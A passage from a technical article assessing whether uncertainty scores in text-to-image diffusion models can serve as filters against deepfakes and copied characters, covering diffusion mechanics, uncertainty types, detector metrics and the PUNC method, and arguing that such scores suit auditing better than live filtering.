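# Uncertainty signals in image generators as a safeguard against deepfakes and copied characters

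## The proposal and the background it needs

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney are well-known examples, and ChatGPT has one built in. Most of the pictures people make with them are harmless, but some are fake photographs of real people or copies of cartoon characters whose owners never gave permission. Companies that run generators try to block requests for those pictures while allowing the rest, so they need a signal that separates the two kinds of request.

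One candidate signal is prompt uncertainty, or how unsure a generator is about what picture a prompt calls for. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Belkhir and colleagues, 2025) developed ways to measure it and listed copyright protection among the possible uses. The paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR. Its preprint (Franchi, Trong and colleagues, 2024) also listed preventing deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures of real people.

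### What the proposal claims

The preprint contains two versions of the claim. The first is that developers can audit a model by measuring its uncertainty, which gives insight into what its training data contained. A developer who learns that a model can draw Darth Vader at least knows there is a risk to manage. The second appears in the conclusion, where Franchi and colleagues write of "safeguarding against unauthorized content generation, including deepfakes and copyrighted characters", which sounds more like a filter on live requests.

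Their experiments bear more directly on auditing. They tested whether four generators could produce recognisable politicians and famous characters, and at no point did they run a filter that tried to block one. A working filter would need several things that neither the preprint nor the supplement to the 2025 paper provides:

- A direction. Should high uncertainty set off the flag, or low uncertainty?
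- A threshold, i.e. the score at which a request counts as flagged.
- An action. The operator might refuse, ask the user what they meant, pass the request to a human reviewer, or quietly generate something else.
- A way to tell authorised from unauthorised use. An artist employed by Disney and a counterfeiter can type the same words about Mickey Mouse.

Gaps like these are normal in a paper mainly about measurement, but they leave the safeguard as a suggestion. Anyone who wants to assess it has to supply the missing details first.

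### From prompt to picture

All four generators in the study are diffusion models, as are most of the models in the research on this topic. To train a diffusion model, the developer adds random noise to a captioned image and has a neural network predict that noise from the noisy image, the caption and a number giving the stage of the noising process. The training error is the squared difference between the added noise and the predicted noise. Many generators are trained on images from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of pictures and captions from the web.

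To make a new picture, the trained model runs the process in reverse, starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time.

A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into lists of numbers (embeddings) that the image model can use. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) explains that a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and truncates or pads every prompt to 77 tokens. The encoder then produces one embedding per position. The image model uses all 77 through cross-attention, a type of layer that lets each region of the emerging picture draw on the embeddings most relevant to it. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion,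 built cross-attention layers into the architecture.

CLIP's training concentrates the meaning of the whole prompt in the embedding at the position that marks the end of the text, and in Stable Diffusion 1.4 the padding embeddings largely duplicate it. Kim and No took prompts for which the model had memorised a training image, blanked out the embeddings at the positions of the prompt's words, and still got pictures close to the originals. So the image model does not work directly from the text that a keyword filter would read.

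Newer generators change these parts but keep much the same sequence of steps. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the older image network with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and PixArt replaces CLIP's text encoder with one that has 4.7 billion parameters, according to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025).

Once it has the embeddings, the program draws a block of random numbers as the starting noise. The seed, a number that the user or the program gives the random-number generator, determines this noise, so the same prompt with the same seed and settings gives the same picture. A new seed normally changes the composition, colours and background, while the things that the prompt names should stay. The exception is memorised prompts, which make the model closely reproduce a particular training image. Kim and No show examples where Stable Diffusion returns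 the same picture for such a prompt whatever the seed.

The network then predicts the noise in the block, the program subtracts some of it, and the network predicts again. Franchi and colleagues ran three of their generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and PixArt-Σ) for 20 steps each, while the fourth, SDXS, needs only one. In models of the Stable Diffusion family, the block is a compressed representation of the image, and a decoder expands it into pixels at the end (*CoCoNO*, 2024).

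One more ingredient matters for what follows. Left to these steps alone, a model tends to follow the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced what is now the standard remedy. They trained a single network both with and without its conditioning information (in their case an image category, in a text-to-image model the caption) by randomly withholding it during training. At every denoising step the program can therefore obtain two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and combine them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models*, write the combination in a form equivalent to this:

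$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\,(\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

Here

- $\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}}$ is the network's noise prediction when it receives the user's prompt,
- $\varepsilon_{\text{empty}}$ is its prediction for the same noisy image at the same step when it receives an empty prompt,
- $s$ is the guidance scale, a number that the user or operator sets, and
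- $\varepsilon$ is the prediction that the program actually uses to remove noise.

The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes. Suppose that, for one number in the block, the empty prediction is 0.20 and the prompted prediction is 0.30. With $s = 1$ the formula gives 0.30, the plain prompted prediction. With $s = 7.5$, the value that Franchi and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, it gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, which goes well past the prompted prediction in the direction that the prompt indicates. (Ho and Salimans use a weight $w$ where $s = 1 + w$. The arithmetic is identical.)

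Ho and Salimans present guidance as a trade-off that improves individual samples but makes them less varied. This complicates measuring uncertainty by generating several pictures and checking how much they differ, because a higher $s$ makes the pictures more alike even though the model itself hasn't changed. Franchi and colleagues ran PixArt-Σ with guidance set to 4.5 and SDXS without guidance, so differences in variety among their four models partly reflect the guidance settings.

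### Two kinds of uncertainty

An image generator's uncertainty about a prompt can come from the prompt itself (aleatoric uncertainty) or from the generator's training (epistemic uncertainty).

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from a prompt that is vague or garbled and so fits many pictures. In the preprint's example, someone who wants a fish types "fis", and the generator may draw a fish or a fist. Correcting the typo would resolve the uncertainty, but more training data would not, because only the user knows which picture they wanted.

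Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge about something named in the prompt. For example, a model trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cannot produce the face of Kishida Fumio, the former prime minister of Japan. More training data would help, but a clearer prompt would not, because his name already identifies the person to show.

Franchi and colleagues call their view of epistemic uncertainty intuitive and informal, and in practice the two kinds of uncertainty can mix. For example, a prompt that gives only a common name is ambiguous, and the name may also belong to someone the model has never seen. Still, the division is standard. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) applies it to video generators, and lists vague prompts, limited training data and the randomness of physical events among the sources of uncertainty about a video.

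Both definitions concern what a picture depicts, and comparing pixels can be misleading about that. In the preprint's example, swapping a zebra's black and white stripes produces an image that is numerically far from the original, yet both images show a zebra and neither suggests uncertainty about the prompt. The preprint's method therefore captions the generated image and compares the caption with the prompt, instead of comparing images with each other.

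Researchers can test a measure of epistemic uncertainty with out-of-distribution prompts, which describe subjects that were rare or absent in a model's training data and that the model therefore probably learned little about. Franchi and colleagues built theirs around satellite images, close-ups of textures and microscope slides, all of which are scarce in LAION-5B. Whether a prompt is out-of-distribution depends on the model. For a generator trained mainly on satellite images, prompts about cartoon characters would be out-of-distribution. Being out-of-distribution also doesn't determine whether a prompt is harmful. A request for a microscope slide of muscle tissue is harmless even if the model handles it poorly.

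### How researchers score a detector

An uncertainty measure gives each prompt a score. To test whether the scores are useful for detection, researchers compare those of target cases, which the detector should flag, with those of ordinary cases, which it should not. Two summary figures appear throughout this literature.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen target case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary case. If two target prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and three ordinary prompts score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the target scores higher in five of the six possible target-ordinary pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A figure well below 50% means the detector tends to score ordinary cases higher than target cases.

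AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but rather uninformative for anyone who has to run one. FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% detection) is more relevant to operators. It is the share of ordinary cases that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of target cases, so lower is better.

This second figure matters because image generators are used so heavily. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If each image came from one ordinary request, a detector with an FPR95 of 10% would wrongly flag 400 million requests a week, and even a rate of 1% would mean 40 million. The harm to users depends on how the system responds to a flagged request. A follow-up question is a small nuisance, but refusing that many requests outright would make the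 product close to unusable for some people.

Neither figure means much unless the reader knows which cases the researchers chose as targets. An excellent AUROC for telling microscope prompts from everyday ones shows only that a detector can find microscope prompts. Testing whether it can also find requests for deepfakes requires a test set that includes them.

### What a safeguard would have to stop

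A deepfake uses a real person's likeness, and the harm comes mainly from deception, lack of consent, or both. A fabricated photograph of a head of government taking a bribe does damage because viewers may believe it. A sexual image of a classmate does damage even if every viewer knows it is fake, because she never agreed to it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) covers generators made for non-consensual pictures, while the preprint covers deepfakes of politicians and other prominent people.

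A generated picture of a real person can be harmless, for example if the person commissioned it or if it is an obvious caricature. Whether it is harmful depends on whether the person agreed to it, whether viewers will take it for a photograph, and where it will appear. These facts are often missing from the prompt, and some of them are not settled until after the picture exists.

Roughly speaking, copyright in a sufficiently distinctive character protects the recognisable figure in any pose, setting or style of drawing, so a picture of Pikachu riding a bicycle can infringe even if no artist ever drew that scene before. With a photograph, the concern is a close copy of one image, and a company can at least compare a new picture against the original. A character has no single original to compare against, and there is no limit to the number of pictures that could infringe. Whether a picture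 infringes also depends on permission and on the exceptions that different countries allow for parody and similar uses.

### Where a check can sit

An operator can intervene at three points.

A prompt check screens the text of a request before any image is generated. The crudest kind is a list of forbidden words. Chen and colleagues report that Midjourney banned prompts containing the term "Afghan" to prevent copies of the copyrighted photograph *Afghan Girl*, and they cite evidence that such restrictions do not fully prevent the copying of protected images. The ban must also have blocked many unrelated requests, such as those about Afghan food or history. Prompt checks can be much more sophisticated, but all of them take little compute and can examine only what the user typed.

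An in-generation check uses the model's internal computation while the picture is forming. Chen and colleagues describe one, from earlier work by Wen and colleagues, that targets memorised prompts. At the first denoising step, the program computes the size of the bracketed term in the guidance formula, $\lVert \varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{empty}} \rVert$, which tends to be unusually large for memorised prompts. If the value is below a threshold $\lambda$, generation proceeds normally. If it is above, the program adjusts the prompt's embedding until the value drops below $\lambda$ and then generates from the adjusted version. Unlike the uncertainty proposal, this check specifies whether high or low values are suspect, where the threshold lies and what happens when a prompt crosses it. Those details also make a trade-off visible, since a lower $\lambda$ suppresses more copying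 but pulls the picture further from what the user asked for.

Checks of this kind need access to the model's internals. The company that runs a generator has that access. Anyone who downloads an open model has it too, but can also switch the check off.

An output check inspects the finished image before the user receives it. It can catch a face or character that wasn't named in the prompt, but the image has to be generated first. Large services can combine several checks. According to OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, some requests are refused before they reach the image system. A safety model that handles both text and images then examines everything that goes into the generator, including uploaded pictures, and afterward the result. It can block at either point.

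A filter built on the prompt uncertainty score that Franchi and colleagues favour would have to work as an output check. Although the score concerns the prompt, it depends on a caption of a generated image, so an operator cannot compute it until the generator has produced at least one picture. By then, the operator could also check the picture directly for the politician or the character. A later method, *EMoE* (2025), estimates epistemic uncertainty early in generation by sending the same starting noise through different expert components of a model and measuring how far they disagree. It needs a model with such components, or several compatible models to combine. The paper presents the method as a diagnostic for unreliable prompts and for gaps in a model's coverage of languages, and its conclusions do not mention blocking anything.

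## The argument: does uncertainty separate forbidden prompts from allowed ones?

A filter on live requests needs four things to be true:

1. Forbidden and allowed prompts differ in uncertainty.
2. The operator can measure the difference early enough to act on it.
3. Some threshold catches most forbidden prompts without flagging too many allowed ones.
4. A flag leads to an action that reduces harm.

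Measuring uncertainty early is mostly a fairly tractable engineering problem. The bigger problem is that forbidden and allowed prompts may not differ in uncertainty at all.

### Four prompts

Say that a model "knows" a subject if it can draw it recognisably when a prompt names it. Epistemic uncertainty should then be low for subjects the model knows and high for subjects it doesn't. Here is one prompt for each combination of knowledge and permission:

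| | Free to draw | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the model (low uncertainty) | a golden retriever | a famous cartoon mouse |
| Unknown to the model (high uncertainty) | a rare tissue slide | a named private person |

A filter has to separate forbidden prompts from allowed ones, but uncertainty is high for some prompts of each kind and low for others. Blocking high-uncertainty prompts stops the private person, but it also stops the tissue slide, which is allowed, and lets the mouse character through. If the filter blocks low-uncertainty prompts instead, it catches the mouse but also blocks the retriever, which is allowed, and misses the private person.

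Even a perfect measure of uncertainty does no better than guessing on these four prompts. Suppose it gives both prompts in the top row the same low score and both in the bottom row the same high score. Pairing each restricted prompt with each free one gives four comparisons. The private person scores above the retriever, the mouse scores below the slide, and the other two pairs tie. If each tie counts as half, the AUROC is 2/4, or 50%.

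Real requests do not divide evenly among the four cells, so uncertainty may be somewhat informative in practice. For example, if most restricted requests are for famous characters and politicians, they will tend to have low uncertainty, but so will the huge number of harmless requests for dogs, sunsets and birthday cakes.

Whether a prompt is allowed can change without the model's uncertainty changing, and vice versa. If Disney licenses Mickey Mouse to a toy company, the company's requests for pictures of him become legitimate, but the model's uncertainty about his appearance stays the same. Retraining the model without any pictures of him will raise its uncertainty, but nobody gains or loses any rights. Permission depends on ownership, licences, consent and use, and the model's weights record none of these reliably.

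### How many pictures a model needs to see

The split between known and unknown subjects is real, and there is good evidence of where it falls. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for the "imitation threshold", the smallest number of training images of a person or art style that a model needs to produce recognisable imitations.

The direct way to find it would be to train many copies of a model, each with a different number of pictures of the same person. They put the cost at about $10 million for a single subject with 100,000 available images. So they compared different people and styles within models that already existed:

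1. They collected 400 names for each of four groups: celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles.
2. They searched the captions in the models' training data for each name, then used a face or style recogniser to discard images that didn't show the subject. On average only 60% of the images whose captions gave the name did show it.
3. They generated 1,000 pictures per name and measured how closely these resembled the training images.
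4. They sorted the names by image count and used a standard statistical method to find the count at which resemblance first jumped.

The jumps came at these numbers of images:

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 200 to 600, which is a little high, since three of these eight figures are below 200.)

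Fifteen participants rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of them below the threshold, and their ratings matched the predicted side of the threshold 82.5% of the time. Agreement was 95% for art styles, but that figure comes from one expert rating 20 styles.

The raw count of training images is a decent guide to what a model can draw, but variant spellings of names and group photographs can make it misleading. The actor Thandiwe Newton appeared to have only 172 images, yet Stable Diffusion imitated her far better than it imitated people with similar counts. Many captions spelled her name "Thandie", and counting both spellings brought the total to 12,349. Cacee Cobb had 706 images, well above the threshold, but the model imitated her poorly, and she was alone in only six of them.

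The method also assumes that people within a group are interchangeable and that every image contributes equally to training. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is false in some cases. They studied only older Stable Diffusion models and only initial training on a large dataset. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on pictures of one subject, is designed to work with far fewer images.

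In a newer experiment, reported in *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the developers of an open image generator added photographs of a volunteer who had not appeared in its training data before. The face became fully recognisable after about 4,500 exposures in the language of the prompt. Each showing of a picture during training counts as one exposure, so a single photograph can account for many, and the figure isn't directly comparable with Verma and colleagues' 364 images.

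Other work supports the general link between frequency and ability. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared natural images with images from four generators and found larger mismatches for concepts that are rare in natural images. Fame is a weaker guide. *NAMESAKES* (2026), a dataset of 1,269 names from Wikipedia, tests whether a model has memorised a person's identity. The correlation between fame and memorisation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across models, so fame explains roughly 13% to 28% of the variation.

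All of this helps to tell the top row of the table from the bottom row, but not to tell the columns apart. The training data contains about 213,000 images in Van Gogh's style, far above any of the thresholds, and he died in 1890, so his paintings are long out of copyright.

### Unfamiliar is a different question from forbidden

Researchers have used uncertainty to find unfamiliar inputs for years, mainly with image classifiers, which assign each picture one of a fixed set of labels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most of this work confuses uncertainty about which label fits a picture with the question of whether any label fits. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can be unsure which of the two a picture shows, yet label an airplane "cat" with high confidence because the airplane happens to resemble a cat on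 the features the classifier learned for telling cats from dogs.

Their experiments show errors in both directions. Familiar photographs with several objects in them produce high uncertainty, because more than one label is correct. When the task was to tell such photographs from truly unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only around 60%. Meanwhile, unfamiliar pictures often produce low uncertainty. Across 14 classifiers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the uncertainty-based methods on average also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. (That is a rate of missed targets, so it isn't the FPR95 defined earlier.)

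Li and colleagues think that measuring only epistemic uncertainty would not fix this. As a classifier trained on cats and dogs sees more of them, its epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero, even though it could still be shown an airplane. In their test with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of images outside those classes got worse as the training data grew.

Generative models do not escape either. A model that learns the probability $p(x)$ of each image $x$ under its training data still doesn't know how probable that image is under some other source. By Bayes' rule, the chance that $x$ came from elsewhere depends on the ratio

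$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{elsewhere})}{p(x)}$$

and knowing the denominator alone tells you nothing about the ratio in general. Li and colleagues also found that a diffusion model's training error could fail badly as a detector of unfamiliar images.

This criticism applies to prompt uncertainty only by analogy, because the evidence comes mostly from image classifiers, whereas prompt uncertainty concerns a generator that receives text. Li and colleagues also accept that pre-training on large and varied data usually improves detection. And a detector can be useful in settings where "is the model unsure?" and "is this unfamiliar?" happen to have the same answer.

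A filter against deepfakes and copied characters would have to treat uncertainty as a sign that a prompt is unfamiliar to the model, and unfamiliarity as a sign that the prompt is forbidden. The second assumption is weaker, because famous characters are both familiar and restricted.

Li and colleagues also tried training a classifier with an extra "none of these" class. It worked only when the unfamiliar pictures at test time resembled the ones used in training. That limitation is a bigger problem for a self-driving car, which can meet almost anything, than for an image service, which can list many of the characters and kinds of request it wants to stop and train a detector on labelled examples of them.

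### Do the two kinds of uncertainty come apart?

An operator who wants to question users about vague prompts, but not about gaps in the model's knowledge, must distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Some doubt that anyone can do so cleanly.

Some of the disagreement is about classification. Franchi and colleagues class the uncertainty from a vague prompt as aleatoric. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a survey, uses the request "Write a paragraph about an economist", which leaves open which economist, as an example of epistemic uncertainty. Both choices are defensible. The uncertainty can be called epistemic because the user knows which economist they want, or aleatoric because the training data doesn't contain that information.

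A deeper objection concerns the definition of epistemic uncertainty. The usual test is whether the uncertainty is reducible, meaning that more data can remove it, whereas aleatoric uncertainty remains. The standard introduction, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), is organised around this test. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the test conflicts with the field's usual way of measuring epistemic uncertainty.

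The proof uses a very simple case. There are two places, A and B. At A, every label is a fresh coin flip. At B, the label always equals a hidden bit $J$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data comes from A, and the model has to predict the label $Y_\star$ at B. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the hidden bit and the answer, given the $n$ training examples $D_n$:

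$$I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n) = \log 2 \quad \text{for every } n$$

That is one bit of uncertainty, and all of it counts as epistemic because knowing $J$ would remove it. But no amount of data from A reduces it, so it can't be epistemic by the usual definition, even though a single example from B would remove it.

Young concludes that there are three categories of uncertainty instead of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove. The private person in the table fits the last category. If there are no photographs of her on the web, another billion web images won't teach the model her face, but one photograph from her phone would supply the missing information. This matters for safety because many services accept uploaded photographs. A high uncertainty score for her name,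 measured before an upload, offers little reassurance about what the model can generate afterwards.

The obvious defence is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data or other. Young accepts this but points out that reducibility then depends on the data source, and that researchers who rely on the definition in practice usually mean more data of the same kind. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) takes a compatible view, using the example of a coin toss that is random to most people but predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. On this view, the two kinds of uncertainty are meaningful once you fix a model of the situation. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating classifiers, keeps the distinction while granting that extra measurements can shrink the supposedly irreducible part, and a clarifying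 question to the user is one such measurement.

Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, agree that variation among a diffusion model's samples mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, but they offer a way to isolate the epistemic part. They hold the random noise fixed and calculate how much the output would shift under small plausible changes to the network's weights. The method worked well on toy data and synthetic time series, but they didn't test it on image prompts.

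The split seems usable for a filter if the operator specifies what information could resolve the uncertainty: another sentence from the user, more training images, or a photograph. But a cleaner split would only describe the rows of the table more precisely.

### Timing and thresholds

Measuring early is the easiest of the four conditions to meet. The score that Franchi and colleagues favour needs a finished picture, and one of the rival methods they adapted runs the network about 50 times as often as drawing a single picture requires. *EMoE* is much quicker because it scores the prompt after the first denoising step. Its fastest version takes an average of 4.5 seconds per image, compared with 3.58 seconds without scoring, an increase of about 26%. That delay is tolerable for some services, and an operator who refuses a request at that point also avoids drawing the rest of the picture.

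The threshold is harder, and there is a principled way to see why. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the familiar two-way split is too simple for everything researchers use it for. They propose starting from the decision that someone has to make. Uncertainty is then the loss you still expect after choosing the best available action:

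$$h = \min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(a, z)]$$

Here

- $z$ is the fact you don't know,
- $a$ is the action you choose,
- $\ell(a, z)$ is the loss from taking that action when the fact is $z$, and
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over your beliefs about $z$.

For a filter, $z$ is whether the request is forbidden, and the simplest actions are to allow it or refuse it. Suppose wrongly allowing a request causes a loss of 20 units and wrongly refusing one causes a loss of 1 unit. If the probability that the request is forbidden is $p$, allowing it has an expected loss of $20p$ and refusing it has an expected loss of $1 - p$. These are equal at $p = 1/21$, or about 4.8%, so the operator should refuse the request if $p$ is higher and allow it if $p$ is lower.

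This gives a sensible threshold on $p$, the probability that the request is forbidden. The generator's uncertainty about the picture matters only as evidence about $p$, and the four prompts suggest that it is weak evidence. An operator could still choose a cut-off on picture uncertainty by trial and error, but it would need labelled forbidden and allowed prompts, and it could use those to train a detector directly.

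### Refusing, asking or showing several pictures

If a filter flags a prompt as uncertain and the prompt is merely vague, refusing it is a poor choice, since most people who type too little are not trying to hide anything.

Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, built systems at Google DeepMind that ask a question instead. The systems list what the picture might contain, with a probability and an importance score for each item. One of the three prototypes multiplies importance by entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and asks about the item with the highest result. To use illustrative numbers, in a prompt about breakfast on a wooden table, the cuisine might have an importance of 0.9 and an entropy of 1 bit, for a score of 0.9. The type of wood might have an entropy of 2 bits but an importance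 of only 0.2, for a score of 0.4, so the system would ask about the cuisine. Hahn and colleagues say that uncertainty alone is not a good enough reason to ask.

The approach worked well for its purpose. The tests on everyday photographs used a simulated user who had a particular image in mind. Over 15 rounds of questions, the average match between the picture and the full description rose from 0.298 to 0.775, where 1 is a perfect match. Human raters preferred a picture from one of the questioning systems in more than 80% of cases. In a survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 91% thought clarifying questions could help them or probably would.

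The prototype that did best on nearly all the automatic measures chose its questions by giving a language model the conversation so far and some principles for asking good questions, without using the explicit probabilities. So an operator can get much of the benefit of clarification without a numerical uncertainty score.

Asking users questions is a limited safeguard. Hahn and colleagues were trying to help users who leave out details, not to catch people who want something forbidden. Someone who wants a forbidden picture can answer the questions too, and each answer may bring the result closer to it. They can also lie if the system asks whether the person in the picture has consented. But an answer may turn a hint into a name that an ordinary name check can catch, as when someone asks for "that famous mouse" and then picks "Mickey Mouse" from a list.

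Another option is to show several interpretations. *MAR-MAER* (2026) describes a generator that does this for prompts like "a feeling of nostalgia" by drawing a different random value for the intended meaning each time. Showing several pictures is friendlier than refusing and quicker than asking the user what they meant, but it can make accidental copying more likely. If each picture for "a cartoon mouse" has a 10% chance of resembling the protected character, and the pictures are independent, a set of four has a 34% chance of including at least one that does.

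### Stopping on low uncertainty

The best case for a filter treats low uncertainty, rather than high, as the warning sign, because it marks the requests that the model can carry out. A model can only copy what it has learned. If it has never seen a private person, a prompt that contains only her name will produce a stranger instead of her likeness. Detectors for memorised prompts use a similar logic when they flag unusually strong responses.

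An image generator can also be confident about harmless subjects, such as a golden retriever. Suppose one request in 100 is for a restricted character and the model is confident about 80% of the other 99. A filter that blocks every confident request would block about 79 harmless requests for each restricted one.

This version needs a second source of information about rights, such as a list of protected names. The generator could then refuse only when the prompt names something on the list and a low uncertainty score indicates that the model can draw it. But with this rule, the list is what separates forbidden prompts from allowed ones. The score only spares users refusals when the model would have drawn the character badly anyway, and a wrongly high score lets a good copy through.

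### Triggering a closer check

A more modest idea is to use the score to choose which requests get a more expensive inspection, for example by a vision-language model or a human reviewer. False alarms then waste some time and money but don't block anyone.

The trigger is worthwhile only if it catches most of the forbidden requests and adds less time than it saves. Requests it misses are never inspected, so if it catches 90% of the forbidden ones and inspection catches 95% of those, the whole system catches about 86%. Suppose that inspecting a picture takes one second and the trigger forwards 30% of requests. The trigger then saves an average of 0.7 seconds of inspection per request, but the fastest version of *EMoE* adds 0.92 seconds, so the operator would do better to inspect everything.

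A trigger on low uncertainty forwards most ordinary traffic, while a trigger on high uncertainty misses the mouse and delays people whose requests are rare in the training data. *EMoE* gives a prompt about two teddy bears in the grass higher uncertainty in Finnish than in English, and its scores separate Finnish prompts from English ones with an AUROC of 73.9%. Rare cultural subjects probably have the same problem. *CuRe* (2025), a study of cultural artefacts in image generators, counted how often each artefact's name appears in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found a long tail of rare ones in every broad category.

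The most promising use of high uncertainty is probably to spot prompts that someone has garbled on purpose to get past a word list, but even this use is limited. A misspelled "Mickey Mouse" is a threat only if the model still draws the mouse, and in that case its uncertainty isn't very high.

### Auditing what a model has learned

Auditing is a much less demanding use of the uncertainty score. The auditor begins with a list of protected characters and real people, so the score doesn't have to show which subjects are allowed. The audit can be slow because no user is waiting, and nobody has to choose a threshold for live traffic. The result is a list of restricted subjects that the model can draw, which the developer can use to decide which training images to remove, which licences to buy and which names to add to other filters.

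An audit does need a score that tracks ability, and the evidence for that is more encouraging. *EMoE* gave the highest uncertainty scores in the languages where pictures matched their prompts worst, with a correlation of −0.79 across 25 languages. Measures of this type still call for caution, because Young proved that in two idealised training regimes the disagreement among separately trained networks reflects the training procedure, not gaps in what the networks have learned. The *EMoE* result suggests that disagreement can still be informative in practice, at least about broad gaps in coverage.

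Methods that work from a model's outputs are especially useful when outsiders can't see the training data, as with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 [dev]. They can also avoid some counting errors. An auditor who counted only captions with the spelling "Thandiwe Newton" would have placed her well below the threshold, but the generated pictures showed that the model could draw her. However, the auditor has to repeat the audit whenever the model changes, because fine-tuning a copy on a few photographs can enable it to draw a face that it couldn't draw before.

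## Benchmark experiments on prompt uncertainty

An audit of this kind needs a score that rises when a generator can't draw what a prompt describes. Franchi and colleagues propose PUNC (Prompt-based UNCertainty estimation) as a candidate. They tested it against three methods that compare images, on prompts they had deliberately made unfamiliar, vague or garbled.

They describe their work as the first to measure a text-to-image model's uncertainty about its prompt. That is roughly right, although *Risk-Aware Image Generation by Estimating and Propagating Uncertainty* (2023) had already described a variant of Stable Diffusion that tracks uncertainty from the prompt to the picture, marks uncertain regions and adjusts prompts to reduce that uncertainty.

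### How PUNC works

PUNC has three steps:

1. The generator draws one picture from the prompt.
2. A vision-language model writes a caption for the picture. In the main experiments this is Molmo, an open model with 7 billion parameters.
3. A formula compares the caption with the prompt. The worse the match, the higher the uncertainty score.

Because of step 1, PUNC can only serve as an output check. (In the paper's formula for step 2, the captioner also receives the user's prompt. If it really reads the prompt, it could repeat words that the picture doesn't support.)

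Recall is the share of the prompt that reappears in the caption, and precision is the share of the caption that matches the prompt. Franchi and colleagues interpret low recall as epistemic uncertainty, because a generator that hasn't learned a subject tends to leave it out. They interpret low precision as aleatoric uncertainty, because a vague prompt leaves the generator to add things the prompt didn't mention.

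They try two families of formulas. The simplest to follow is ROUGE-L, which researchers originally used to grade automatic summaries:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}(C, P)}{|P|} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{LCS}(C, P)}{|C|}$$

Here

- $P$ is the prompt and $C$ is the caption,
- $|P|$ and $|C|$ are their lengths in words, and
- $\text{LCS}(C, P)$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

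If the prompt is "a red fish on a plate" (six words) and the captioner writes "a red fish on a white plate beside a lemon" (ten words), all six prompt words appear in the caption in the right order. Recall is therefore 6/6, or 100%, and precision is 6/10, or 60%. On the reading above, the generator had learned everything the prompt named, but had to add the lemon and the colour of the plate.

A variant called ROUGE-$n$ counts matching runs of $n$ words and ignores where they occur:

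$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{g} \min(\text{count}(g, C),\ \text{count}(g, P))}{\sum_{g} \text{count}(g, P)}$$

The sum is over every sequence of words $g$, and precision uses the caption's counts in the denominator instead. With $n = 1$, the fish example gives the same recall of 6/6 and precision of 6/10. The two formulas give different scores when the word order changes. For the caption "a plate on a red fish", ROUGE-1 recall is still 6/6, but ROUGE-L recall is 3/6.

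Both versions of ROUGE need exact matches. If the captioner writes "a crimson fish in a dish", the only shared words are "a", "fish" and "a", so recall drops to 3/6 even though the picture may be exactly right. BERTScore deals with this by comparing embeddings instead of words:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \max_{c \in C} \cos(p, c) \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \max_{p \in P} \cos(c, p)$$

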